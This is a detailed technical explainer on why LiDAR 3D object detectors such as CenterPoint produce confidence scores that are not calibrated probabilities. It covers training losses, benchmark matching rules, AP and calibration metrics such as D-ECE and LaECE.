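# Confidence calibration in LiDAR 3D object detectors: why a detector can be confident about an object that does not exist

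## What does a LiDAR 3D detector do, and when is its confidence calibrated?

A LiDAR 3D object detector is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the distances a laser scanner has measured around a vehicle and returns a list of boxes. Each box gives the position, size and heading of a supposed object, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars use the boxes to track other road users and avoid hitting them.

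Whether a LiDAR 3D detector's score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the object exists can only be judged over many detections. If the detector reports a car 40 metres ahead with a score of 0.9 and the road there is empty, that one error is weak evidence that its scores are unreliable. Calibration matters because the vehicle's tracking and planning software uses these scores. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) warns that miscalibrated confidences can make this software brittle and raise the risk.

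### From laser pulses to points

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor emits a short infrared pulse, times its echo and computes the range as R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the round-trip time. An echo after 267 nanoseconds puts the surface 40 metres away. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) describes direct timing as the most popular of three ranging methods. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions, and one sweep produces a point cloud, which is a set of 3D positions, each with the strength of the returned light. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) rates this kind of data as highly reliable for locating objects but much weaker for identifying them.

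Sunlight can trigger the receiver without any echo, but this is unlikely to explain why a detector reports a car that is not there. Guo calculates that with the trigger level at five times the background noise, a range reading is correct with probability 99.977%, even for an echo at the limit of detection. At that rate, a cloud of 100,000 points would contain about two dozen false ones, scattered over the whole scene and unlikely to form the outline of a car.

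The loss of points with distance is a bigger problem. The beams leave the sensor at fixed angles, so fewer of them hit a car that is farther away. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) recorded the same vehicles with four roadside sensors and calculated how many beams fall on each vehicle. Their 80-beam sensor puts 43 beams on a car at 20 metres, 21 at 40 metres and 10 at 80 metres. The horizontal gaps between points also widen with distance, so doubling the distance leaves roughly a quarter of the points. Manufacturers reduce the effect by concentrating beams near the horizon. In the *MR-LiDAR* comparison, 80 evenly spaced beams would put only 14, 7 and 4 on the car at those distances. In *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density*, Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026) mounted a 128-channel sensor on a car, and 104 of its channels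 lie within a band of about ten degrees.

An object's size and any obstruction also affect how many points it returns. Cui and colleagues found that a bicycle at 20 metres returns about as many points as a car at 40, and that their 128-beam sensor typically lost 78% of a target's points when a parked vehicle partly hid the target. The echo also weakens with the square of the distance, and eye-safety rules limit how far a stronger laser can make up for it. While labelling their recordings, Cui and colleagues found that a target with fewer than about 40 points was just a sparse moving cluster, and they could not determine its extent and orientation from a single sweep. A detector still has to process these hard cases one sweep at a time, and it gives a score to any box it places on such a cluster.

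### From points to boxes

Image-recognition networks take a full grid of pixels as input, but a point cloud is an unordered list of points with large gaps between them. Most LiDAR detectors for driving therefore start by sorting the points into cells. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) divides space into voxels, blocks 20 centimetres wide and 40 high, and trains a network to turn the points in each voxel into a short list of numbers, called features. More than 90% of the voxels are typically empty. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) drops the vertical division and uses columns 16 centimetres square, of which about 97% are empty. This made the detector much faster, at 62 point clouds a second compared with VoxelNet's 4.4.

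Both designs produce an overhead feature map, a view of the scene from above in which each location holds a list of learned numbers. Convolutional layers repeatedly combine each location with its neighbours, so the features at one spot come to depend on the points around it. The final component, the detection head, uses the map to predict a score for each class at each location, along with seven numbers that define a box: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) introduced CenterPoint, a detector that accepts either voxels or pillars. It looks for object centres as peaks on the overhead map, and each object's score depends on the height of its peak.

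A LiDAR-only detector computes its entire output, including the confidence score, from the same features, and it has no second source of evidence that an object exists. Later designs are faster and more accurate, but *PALIN* (2026) still lists sparse points at long range, occlusion and the lack of visual appearance among the weaknesses of LiDAR-only detectors.

### Which boxes count as correct

Judging a detector takes recordings in which people have already marked the objects. Three public datasets dominate the literature:

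- KITTI, from 2012, covers the German city of Karlsruhe and has labels only for objects in front of the car; at 43 metres a car in it is already barely distinguishable, as *3D Object Detection From LiDAR Data Using Distance Dependent Feature Extraction* (2020) illustrates.
- nuScenes, by Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore with 1.4 million boxes, and its labelled objects hold up to 12,000 points at 3 metres but no more than about 100 at 80.
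- The Waymo Open Dataset, which Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) describe in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, has 1,150 scenes of the same length from three American cities, with five LiDARs on each car and around 12 million LiDAR boxes.

A predicted box that matches a labelled object is a true positive, and one that matches nothing is a false positive. Which one a box counts as therefore depends on how a match is defined. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the two boxes share divided by the volume that they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Waymo's benchmark requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. nuScenes instead uses the distance between the two centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Caesar and colleagues chose this because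 a small shift can reduce the IoU of a pedestrian's narrow box to zero.

The same predicted box can count as correct under one matching rule and wrong under another. Suppose a car is 3.9 metres long and the predicted box is exactly the right size but 0.8 metres too far forward. Its IoU is 3.1/4.7, or 0.66, so it is a false positive under Waymo's rule, even though the car exists. It is a true positive under three of the four nuScenes distance limits.

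Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. If a scene has 10 labelled cars and the detector returns 12 boxes, 8 of them correct, precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and recall is 8/10, or 0.8. Users normally set a confidence threshold and discard every box that scores below it. Raising the threshold might leave 7 boxes, 6 of them correct. Precision would then rise to 0.86 and recall would fall to 0.6.

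Average precision (AP), the number that leaderboards report, sums up this trade-off over all thresholds. Sun and colleagues write it as

AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, with dips in the curve levelled out. What matters for calibration is something AP leaves out. Lowering the threshold admits boxes in order of score, so only the order counts. Halve every score and the curve stays where it was, apart from small effects of how a benchmark samples its thresholds. A detector can lead the table with scores that are useless as probabilities.

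### What calibration means

Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it for classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of several classes: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Detection needs an amendment, because a classifier always has something to classify, while a detector can be wrong that there is anything at all, or wrong about where. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore puts precision in the place of accuracy. A detector is calibrated if

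P(correct | score = p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1, where "correct" means that the box is a true positive. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Trust You?*, apply the same idea to the class scores of a LiDAR detector: if it calls 100 objects cars at 0.9, about 90 should be cars.

If 90 of 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 match a labelled object, the detector is calibrated at that score. If only 70 match, it is overconfident by 0.2. If 98 match, it is underconfident, which is also miscalibration. On a plot of observed match frequency against score, overconfidence appears below the diagonal and underconfidence above it.

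Calibration depends on the matching rule, because the rule determines which detections are correct. The misplaced car box above is correct under one benchmark and incorrect under another, so the same scores could be calibrated on the first and overconfident on the second. Even a perfectly calibrated score is therefore the chance that a box matches a label under some rule, which is close to but not the same as the chance that an object exists.

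A detector can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident at some distances. If half of the boxes it scores at 0.9 are near the vehicle, where 98% are correct, and half are far away, where 82% are correct, then 90% are correct overall. The detector counts as calibrated, although it is overconfident about distant boxes, where there are few LiDAR points. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* rules this out with a stricter condition, which is that among boxes with the same score, class, position and size, the fraction that are correct must equal the score.

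A detector can be calibrated without being accurate. If it gave every box a score of 0.3 and was right 30% of the time, it would be calibrated but nearly useless. The definition given here also doesn't penalise missed objects, since they have no box and no score. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) accounts for them in theory by assigning a score of 0 to every location without a box.

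Not all neural networks are overconfident. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a modern image classifier's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while a much smaller and older design was well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Whether a particular LiDAR detector is calibrated therefore has to be measured.

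### Three errors that look alike

A car detected on an empty road is a phantom object, meaning a predicted box that contains no physical object. Benchmarks count phantoms only as false positives, a category that also includes many boxes with a physical object inside.

Lang and colleagues examined PointPillars' errors on KITTI and found that it easily confused pedestrians with poles and tree trunks, often swapped pedestrians and cyclists, and in one scene mistook a pedestrian and a table for a single cyclist. In these cases the laser hit a real surface, but the detector misclassified it. The difference from a phantom matters for a vehicle because a camera or radar pointed at the same spot would confirm that something stands beside the road, but should find nothing where the detector reports a phantom.

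A detector can place a box accurately and still give it a misleading score. Suppose it fits a box closely around a real car and scores it 0.3. The benchmark counts the box as a true positive, but a threshold of 0.5 would discard it. This one box doesn't show that the detector is miscalibrated, because 30% of the boxes that a calibrated detector scores 0.3 are correct. But if 80% of the boxes scored 0.3 are correct, the detector is miscalibrated, and software that relies on the score would underestimate how likely those boxes are to be correct.

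Labels can also be incomplete. In some of the KITTI scenes, PointPillars correctly detected objects that the annotators had missed, and the benchmark counted these detections as false positives. Some apparent overconfidence in published figures may come from such missing labels.

### Why one phantom is not enough

On average, one in ten of the boxes that a calibrated detector scores at 0.9 is false. If none were, 0.9 would be too low. Labelled nuScenes frames contain about 20 vehicles on average. A detector that returned 20 vehicle boxes per frame, all with a calibrated score of 0.9, would average two false boxes per frame. The car on the empty road could be one of them. Such an error is not evidence that the score is miscalibrated, though it may be a good reason not to brake on a score of 0.9 alone.

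A high rate of false positives among high-scoring boxes is evidence that a detector is miscalibrated. If the detector is calibrated, 100 independent boxes scored 0.9 should include about 10 false ones, with a standard deviation of 3. Thirteen false boxes would be unremarkable, but 30 would be more than six standard deviations above the expected number, which chance could not plausibly explain.

That calculation depends heavily on the detections being independent. Waymo's main LiDAR captures a new point cloud every tenth of a second, so a single phantom object that persists for three seconds produces thirty false positives with the same cause. Thirty false boxes from thirty different streets would be much stronger evidence about the detector's calibration.

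## How does CenterPoint compute a confidence score, and is it a probability?

Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, includes a version of CenterPoint and stores each detected object's score in a field named "existence_probability". Autoware Foundation's *lidar centerpoint*, the component's documentation page, lists as a known limit that this field holds the network's classification confidence, "not probability". Most of the reasons the score is not a probability come from how CenterPoint is trained, and one comes from the formula for the final score.

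### A peak on a map

For the Waymo dataset, Yin and colleagues set CenterPoint's overhead feature map to extend 75.2 metres from the car in each direction. Their pillar version divides this area into 470 by 470 cells, or about 220,000, each 32 centimetres wide. A pedestrian typically fills only one cell.

The detection head computes one heatmap for each class from the feature map, so a detector for the ten nuScenes classes produces ten heatmaps. Each heatmap is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, which should be high where an object of that class has its centre. There is no heatmap for "background", and the numbers for one cell across the heatmaps do not have to add up to 1, so the same cell can hold 0.6 for "truck" and 0.5 for "bus".

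CenterPoint turns its heatmap into detections using a method from CenterNet, an image detector that Zhou, Wang and Krähenbühl introduced in *Objects as Points* (2019). A cell counts as a detection if its value is at least as high as those of its eight neighbours. Zhou and colleagues use the value at this peak "as a measure of its detection confidence", and CenterPoint does the same. Other outputs at the same cell supply the rest of the box and the object's speed, but none of them affects the first-stage score, so a car can still get a high score when its predicted length is badly wrong.

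Even the heatmap of an empty road has peaks, though they are only the highest of many low values. CenterNet keeps the 100 highest peaks in each image, however low they are. A detector of this kind therefore always produces candidates, and it reports no objects only when all of them score below the user's confidence threshold.

### What the heatmap learns

To train the heatmaps, Yin and colleagues draw a target heatmap for each class from the labelled boxes. The cell that contains the centre of a labelled object gets the value 1. The cells around it get smaller values according to a Gaussian, or bell curve:

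Y = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance from the centre cell, counted in cells, and σ sets the width of the bell. Yin and colleagues set the radius to σ = max(f(wl), 2), where w and l are the object's width and length. The function f comes from an earlier image detector, which Law and Deng (2018) describe in *CornerNet*. They located a box by two opposite corners, and they chose the radius so that two corners misplaced by no more than that would still give a box with an IoU of at least 0.3 with the label. Larger objects therefore get wider bells. The minimum of two cells is CenterPoint's own addition. Vehicles cover so little of an overhead map that almost every cell is background, and wider bells give the network more cells to learn from.

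The width of the narrowest Gaussian depends on whether its two-cell minimum is a standard deviation or a radius. In Yin and colleagues' formula it appears to be the standard deviation, which makes the target 0.88 one cell from the centre and 0.61 two cells away. If it is a radius, and the standard deviation is a third of that, as in Law and Deng, the two values are 0.32 and 0.01.

During training, a loss function measures how far the predicted heatmap is from the target, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the loss small. For a cell with predicted value p and target Y, the loss that CenterNet and CenterPoint take over from Law and Deng is

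−(1 − p)² log p, if Y = 1,

−(1 − Y)⁴ p² log(1 − p), if Y < 1,

summed over all cells and classes and divided by the number of objects.

A higher p reduces the loss only in the cell that contains the labelled centre. In every other cell the loss is smallest at p = 0, even where the Gaussian target is high, so training does not push the heatmap to reproduce the Gaussian. For a cell with a target of 0.88, the loss is multiplied by (1 − 0.88)⁴, or about 0.0002, so a high p adds almost nothing to it. Law and Deng reduced the penalty near the centre because a near miss still gives a usable box.

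### The second stage

Single-stage CenterPoint uses the peak value as its confidence score. It predicts every property of an object from the features at the object's centre, but the sensor often detects only the side of a car. Yin and colleagues therefore built a two-stage version. The second stage reads the feature map at the centre of the predicted box and at the middle of each of its four sides. A small network uses these features to compute a correction to the box and a second score, which does not depend on the class.

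The training target for the second score comes from the overlap between the predicted box and the labelled one:

I = min(1, max(0, 2·IoU − 0.5)).

The target is 0 for an IoU of 0.25 or less and 1 for an IoU of 0.75 or more. In between, it rises linearly, so a box with an IoU of 0.7 has a target of 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.9. The final score is the square root of the product of the heatmap peak and the second-stage score. If the peak is 0.81 and the second-stage score is 0.9, the final score is √(0.81 × 0.9), or about 0.85.

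On Waymo's validation data, the second stage raised the voxel version's AP, in a form that also accounts for heading, from 66.5 to 68.3 for vehicles and from 62.7 to 65.3 for pedestrians. It added about 6 milliseconds per sweep. On nuScenes it brought no improvement. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because the sensor there returns only about 30,000 points per sweep, a sixth of the number in the Waymo data. A "CenterPoint score" can therefore be a heatmap peak alone in one experiment and a combination of two scores in another, and calibration figures for one do not apply to the other.

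### A probability of what?

A score can be a probability only if it refers to a specific event. In the first stage's training data, that event is that the centre of a labelled object of this class lies in this cell. This is much narrower than the event that an object exists. Suppose a car is certainly there, but the points are equally consistent with its centre being in either of two neighbouring cells. Each cell then has a 50% chance of containing the centre, while the chance that the car exists is 100%.

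LiDAR often leaves an object's centre uncertain. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *CornerPoint3D* that the sensor mainly captures the surfaces facing it, so there may be no points around the centre. A detector has to infer the centre from the visible side and from the object sizes common in its training data. When cars in a new region are larger or smaller, the inferred centre is off. Zhang and colleagues changed CenterPoint to predict each object's nearest corner, where the sensor does have points, and this located the near surfaces better on unfamiliar datasets. Because an ordinary CenterPoint scores the centre, a low score can reflect uncertainty about whether a car is there or about how long it is.

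The second-stage score estimates the average overlap with a real object for similar boxes, rather than the probability that a box is correct. Each training target is the box's IoU, rescaled and clipped to between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy loss is smallest when the score equals the average target for boxes the network cannot distinguish. If all the boxes in such a group have an IoU of 0.5, their targets are 0.5, and so is the ideal score. If half have an IoU of 0.8 and half have 0.2, the targets are 1 and 0, and the ideal score is again 0.5. Under Waymo's 0.7 IoU threshold for vehicles, none of the boxes in the first group is correct and half of those in the second are, so a score of 0.5 does not correspond to a single probability of being correct.

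The mix of training examples also affects what the score means. Yin and colleagues trained the second stage on equal numbers of good and bad boxes, where a good box had an IoU of at least 0.55 with a label. In use, the second stage processes the 500 highest-scoring boxes from the first stage, and few scenes contain close to 250 labelled objects, so good boxes are probably a minority. Suppose, as a simplification, that the second stage only had to separate good boxes from bad ones, and that a certain pattern of features earned a score of 0.9 in the balanced training set. Good boxes with that pattern would outnumber bad ones by nine to one in training. If only one box in ten is good in use, bad boxes are nine times as common relative to good ones as they were in training, and a box with the same pattern has a 50% chance of being good.

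The square root is also a reason not to read the score as a probability. Even if the peak of 0.81 were the probability that a car is there, and the 0.9 were the probability that the box fits given that there is a car, the probability of both would be the product, 0.73. CenterPoint takes the square root of that product and reports 0.85. This conveniently keeps the score between the two inputs, but it is not a rule of probability. The combined score also doesn't show which input was low. A peak of 0.9 with a second-stage score of 0.4 gives 0.6, and so does a peak of 0.36 with a second-stage score of 1, although the first combination means a strong response to a car with a poor predicted fit and the second means a weak response with an excellent predicted fit.

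The two stages also do not check whether the box contains any LiDAR points. For the 2020 nuScenes challenge, Yin and colleagues combined five models and, as a last step, deleted every predicted box with no points inside, although the networks had given all of these boxes scores. This raised mean AP on the validation data from 67.7 to 68.2. Some of the deleted boxes may have enclosed real objects that were hidden from the sensor, but since deleting them raised mean AP, they were on balance false positives.

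### The focal loss and the number it favours

Even for its own narrow event, the heatmap value would not be a probability, because of the loss function. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives a simple example of what a loss should do. Suppose the same input occurs 100 times in the training data, 80 times as a positive and 20 times as a negative. The network has to give the same answer p every time. Cross-entropy adds −log p to the total loss for each positive and −log(1 − p) for each negative, and the total is smallest at p = 0.8. A loss is called strictly proper if the expected loss is always smallest at the true probability and nowhere else.

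The focal loss multiplies each of these terms by a power of the error. The loss is −(1 − p)^γ log p for a positive case and −p^γ log(1 − p) for a negative case, where γ is a setting, usually 2. The extra factor reduces the weight of cases that the network already gets right, so rare and difficult cases count for more. The focal loss became popular through RetinaNet, a 2017 image detector that compared more than 100,000 candidate boxes per image with the labels. Law and Deng recount that nearly all of these candidates were background and that the imbalance slowed training.

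The example with 80 positives shows the side effect. At p = 0.8 and γ = 2, the loss is 0.009 for each positive case, compared with 0.22 under cross-entropy, and 1.03 for each negative case, compared with 1.61. The 20 negatives now account for almost all of the loss, and the network can reduce it by lowering p for all 100 cases. The average loss falls from 0.21 at p = 0.8 to 0.13 at p = 0.62. Komisarenko and Kull put the minimum at around 0.62, so a network that minimized this loss perfectly would output about 0.62 for something that happens 80% of the time.

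Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the problem is general: the focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. They also derived the exact relation between the best answer and the truth. With two classes, if p is the value that minimises the expected focal loss, the true probability is

η = h(p) / (h(p) + h(1 − p)), where h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v].

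With γ = 0, the focal loss is cross-entropy, h(v) equals v, and the formula reduces to η = p. With γ = 2, h(0.75) is 4.40 and h(0.25) is 0.231, so η is 4.40/4.63, or 0.95. So when the true probability is 0.95, the score that minimizes the expected loss is about 0.75. By symmetry, the optimal score for a true probability of 0.05 is about 0.25. The optimal score equals the true probability only at 0, 0.5 and 1. An optimal score of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.997.

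Charoenphakdee and colleagues call this underconfidence, because the more likely of the two answers always gets too low a number. In a detector, the score therefore understates the chances of a likely car but overstates those of an unlikely one. A candidate with a 5% chance of being real would get a score of 0.25. A user who set the threshold at 0.2, believing this excluded anything with less than a 20% chance of being real, would let it through.

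Komisarenko and Kull found that training with the focal loss is equivalent to training with a proper loss after passing the network's output through a fixed function that makes it more extreme. The detector reports its output without applying this function, so its scores are less extreme. For two classes, the function is very close to multiplying the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant of about 0.95γ + 0.85. With γ = 2, the constant is about 2.75, so the output that minimizes the focal loss has log-odds little more than a third of the true log-odds.

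These figures hold for the plain focal loss with two classes. CenterPoint's version has an additional factor, (1 − Y)⁴, which reduces the penalty for false alarms near a labelled centre and so pushes scores up where the plain focal loss would pull them down. For the car whose centre is equally likely to lie in either of two neighbouring cells, the plain focal loss is smallest when each cell scores 0.5, which is the correct probability. With the narrower of the two Gaussians above, CenterPoint's loss counts a false alarm in the neighbouring cell only about a fifth as much, and the best score for each cell rises to about 0.64. With the wider Gaussian, it rises to about 0.96. Neither score matches the 50% chance that the cell holds the centre or the 100% chance that the car exists, and the two scores differ only because the training targets were drawn with Gaussians of different widths. The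 plain focal loss's figures of 0.75 and 0.25 show that a loss can pull scores away from probabilities, but they don't measure how far CenterPoint's scores are off.

A second reason for caution is that real networks minimise the loss on a limited set of training examples, not the expected loss. Each example has a definite label, and a large network can come close to memorising them, which makes it overconfident on new data. The focal loss makes an ideal network underconfident, so the two errors can cancel. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested their correction formula on image classifiers of different sizes. It greatly improved calibration on SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers. On the smaller CIFAR-10, it worsened the calibration of a standard 110-layer network, presumably because the focal loss had been offsetting the network's overconfidence and the formula removed that offset.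 The best γ on CIFAR-10 was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for the 110-layer network. When they cut the 110-layer network's training data to a tenth, its best γ rose to 3.

So we cannot tell from the loss function alone whether a trained CenterPoint is overconfident or underconfident. But the theory does show that nothing in the first stage's training is designed to produce calibrated scores. If the scores are well calibrated, it is because opposing errors happen to cancel, and there is no reason to expect them to keep cancelling when the network or data changes.

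### Why benchmarks do not notice

A small example shows how far scores can drift while AP stays the same. A scene has four labelled cars, and a detector returns five boxes:

| Score | Halved score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
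| 0.50 | 0.25 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The best precision available is 1 for recall up to 0.5, and 0.75 for recall between 0.5 and 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth car, so recall above 0.75 contributes nothing. AP is 100 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75), or 68.75. Halving the scores leaves AP at 68.75 but lowers the average score from 0.70 to 0.35, while the share of correct boxes stays at 0.60. The detector goes from slightly overconfident to severely underconfident, and a vehicle that ignores boxes scoring below 0.5 would now ignore all five.

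Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves AP unchanged. The square root in CenterPoint's final score is such a change, so the boxes would have the same ranking and the same AP without it. In the example with inputs of 0.81 and 0.9, the score is 0.85 with the square root and 0.73 without it, a difference that matters only to someone who reads the score as a probability. Mean AP, the average over classes, is also unaffected by changes in the order between classes, because it ranks the detections of each class separately. A developer could halve all the pedestrian scores and leave the car scores alone without changing the result.

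Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that the focal loss preserves the order of the class probabilities even though it distorts their values. They also note that its reputation rests on tests of accuracy or ranking, such as mean AP. In the two-class case, the distortion never reverses the order of two detections, so it doesn't affect mean AP, which helps to explain why developers adopted the focal loss.

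### Rescoring by predicted overlap

AP does punish one fault in the scores, which is a high rank for a badly placed box. If the detector gives 0.9 to a box with an IoU of 0.5 and 0.7 to a box with an IoU of 0.85, the worse box comes first and counts as a false positive under a strict matching rule. CenterPoint's second stage is one remedy. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *CIA-SSD*, proposed a cheaper one for detectors with a single stage. Their detector has an extra output that predicts the IoU between each box and the true one, and it replaces the classification score c by

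f = c · i^β,

where i is the predicted IoU and β controls how strongly the prediction counts. In their example β is 4. A box with a classification score of 0.9 and a predicted IoU of 0.6 drops to 0.12, while a box with a score of 0.7 and a predicted IoU of 0.85 drops only to 0.37. The better box now ranks first. With this and other changes, CIA-SSD reached an AP of 80.28 for cars of moderate difficulty on the KITTI test set, ahead of all earlier single-stage detectors.

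Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used the same formula in *CenterFormer*. This detector finds objects on a centre heatmap, as CenterPoint does, then refines them with a transformer, a network that relates distant parts of the map. They trained the overlap prediction on the highest IoU between each predicted box and any labelled box.

Rescoring brings the order of the scores closer to the order of box quality, but it does not make the scores themselves more trustworthy. The box that ended up at 0.37 in the example has a predicted IoU of 0.85, well above Waymo's 0.7 limit. If that prediction is reasonably accurate and the car is real, the box has a much better than 37% chance of counting as correct. With β = 1, the same box would score 0.60, so the designer's choice of exponent changes the score by more than 20 percentage points on the same evidence. Raising the predicted IoU to the fourth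 power makes good and mediocre boxes easier to separate, which helps with ranking, but the resulting score is not the probability of any event.

The multiplier is also least reliable for phantom objects. On KITTI's validation data, Zheng and colleagues found that a high predicted IoU usually went with a high real one, but that the predictions became less accurate as the real IoU fell, and a phantom's real IoU is 0. They also trained the IoU prediction only on positive samples, which correspond to labelled objects, so the network was never trained on what to predict for a box on an empty stretch of road. They did see such false boxes, mostly far from the sensor, where points are sparse, and added a separate step to remove them. For each candidate box, the detector adds up the predicted IoUs of all predictions that overlap it, weighted by how much they overlap. If the sum is too small, it discards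 the candidate, whatever its score.

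## How is the calibration of a 3D detector measured?

Researchers measure calibration over groups of detections with similar scores, because a single detection provides little evidence about a detector's scores. The result depends on how they group the detections, which boxes they count as correct, and which they leave out.

### From classifiers to detectors

Researchers usually show a classifier's calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plot the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing each point at the bin's mean confidence rather than its midpoint, because predictions rarely spread evenly within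 a bin. The points also need error bars, since with 50 predictions in a bin, the standard error of the share correct is about 0.07 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.95.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, acc(b) is the share that are correct and conf(b) is the mean confidence.

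A detector can return hundreds of boxes for one scene, so it makes sense to sort boxes into bins and not whole scenes, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains. Precision then takes the place of accuracy, which gives the detection expected calibration error:

D-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |prec(b) − conf(b)|.

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* introduced this measure. It cannot use recall, because recall depends on missed objects, which have no confidence score to bin.

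Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes that fall into two bins:

| Boxes | Mean score | Correct | Precision | Gap | Share of D-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

D-ECE is 0.14, which many papers write as 14%. The number does not show the direction of the error. Here the high scores are overconfident and the low ones slightly underconfident, which only the reliability diagram would show.

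### What counts as correct

A stricter matching rule can nearly triple D-ECE. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, the image detector SSD had a D-ECE of 6.6% when a match required an IoU of 0.6. With the same detector and scores, requiring an IoU of 0.75 raised the D-ECE to 19.7%.

LiDAR studies use both of the standard matching rules from the driving benchmarks. Feng and colleagues evaluated their detector on KITTI and required an IoU of 0.7 for cars, seen from above. *Query2Uncertainty* follows nuScenes and matches boxes by the distance between their centres. One reason to avoid IoU is that it falls faster in three dimensions than in two. A box that is off by a fifth of its size in both directions of a flat image has an IoU of 0.47, and this drops to 0.34 if the box is also off by a fifth in height. Boxes for small objects such as traffic cones can end up with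 almost no overlap. IoU evidently becomes unreliable for 3D boxes before the objects are extremely small, although *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on finding people in infrared images from drones, describes it as stable for vehicle-mounted sensors and broken only for extremely small targets.

Matching by centre distance ignores size and heading. If a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, a predicted box with the right centre and size but turned 90 degrees has an IoU of only one third with the true box. It still counts as a match at every distance threshold.

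Matching by centre distance can also count a phantom object as a correct detection. If the detector misses a pedestrian and places a pedestrian box on empty ground 1.5 metres away, the box counts as a true positive under a 2-metre limit. A strict limit or a rule that requires some overlap is therefore better for measuring how often a detector reports objects in empty places.

### Adding location to the error

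D-ECE treats a barely acceptable box and a perfect one alike. The location-aware error, LaECE, compares the score with a measure of how well the boxes fit. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, give the version for images as

LaECE = (1/K) Σ_c Σ_b (n_bc / N_c) · |conf_c(b) − prec_c(b) · IoU_c(b)|,

where K is the number of classes, the subscript c restricts each quantity to one class, and IoU_c(b) is the mean IoU of the true positives in the bin. For 3D boxes, *Query2Uncertainty* replaces the product of precision and IoU with a quality based on distance. A matched box whose centre is d metres off has the quality

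q = 1 − min(d, 2) / 2,

and a false positive has a quality of 0. The error in each bin is then |conf(b) − q̄(b)|, where q̄(b) is the mean quality of all the boxes in it.

Scores usually cannot be well calibrated on both measures at once. Suppose ten boxes score 0.8 and eight of them match, each with its centre half a metre off. Precision is 0.8, so D-ECE is 0. Each match has a quality of 0.75 and the two unmatched boxes count as 0, so the mean quality is 0.6 and LaECE is 0.2. Lowering every score to 0.6 would bring LaECE to 0 but raise D-ECE to 0.2. Kuzucu and colleagues saw the same conflict on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. They adjusted a detector's scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, and trained it to predict whether boxes were correct. D-ECE fell from 12.8% to 1.3%, while LaECE rose from 13.2% to 15.7%.

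D-ECE is the more direct measure when the question is whether an object exists, provided the matching rule is sensible. With LaECE, a calibrated score of 0.5 may mean that all the boxes loosely surround real cars, or that half fit perfectly and the other half contain no real car.

### Thresholds, bins and classes

Before computing D-ECE, researchers discard boxes below some score. In the example of 100 boxes, discarding everything under 0.5 removes the well-calibrated group and raises D-ECE from 0.14 to 0.20. If a lower threshold instead adds 900 boxes with a mean score of 0.05, of which 45 are correct, D-ECE drops to 0.014, though the original 100 boxes are as overconfident as before. CenterPoint-style detectors always produce many such low-scoring boxes, so a low threshold can make almost any such detector look well calibrated.

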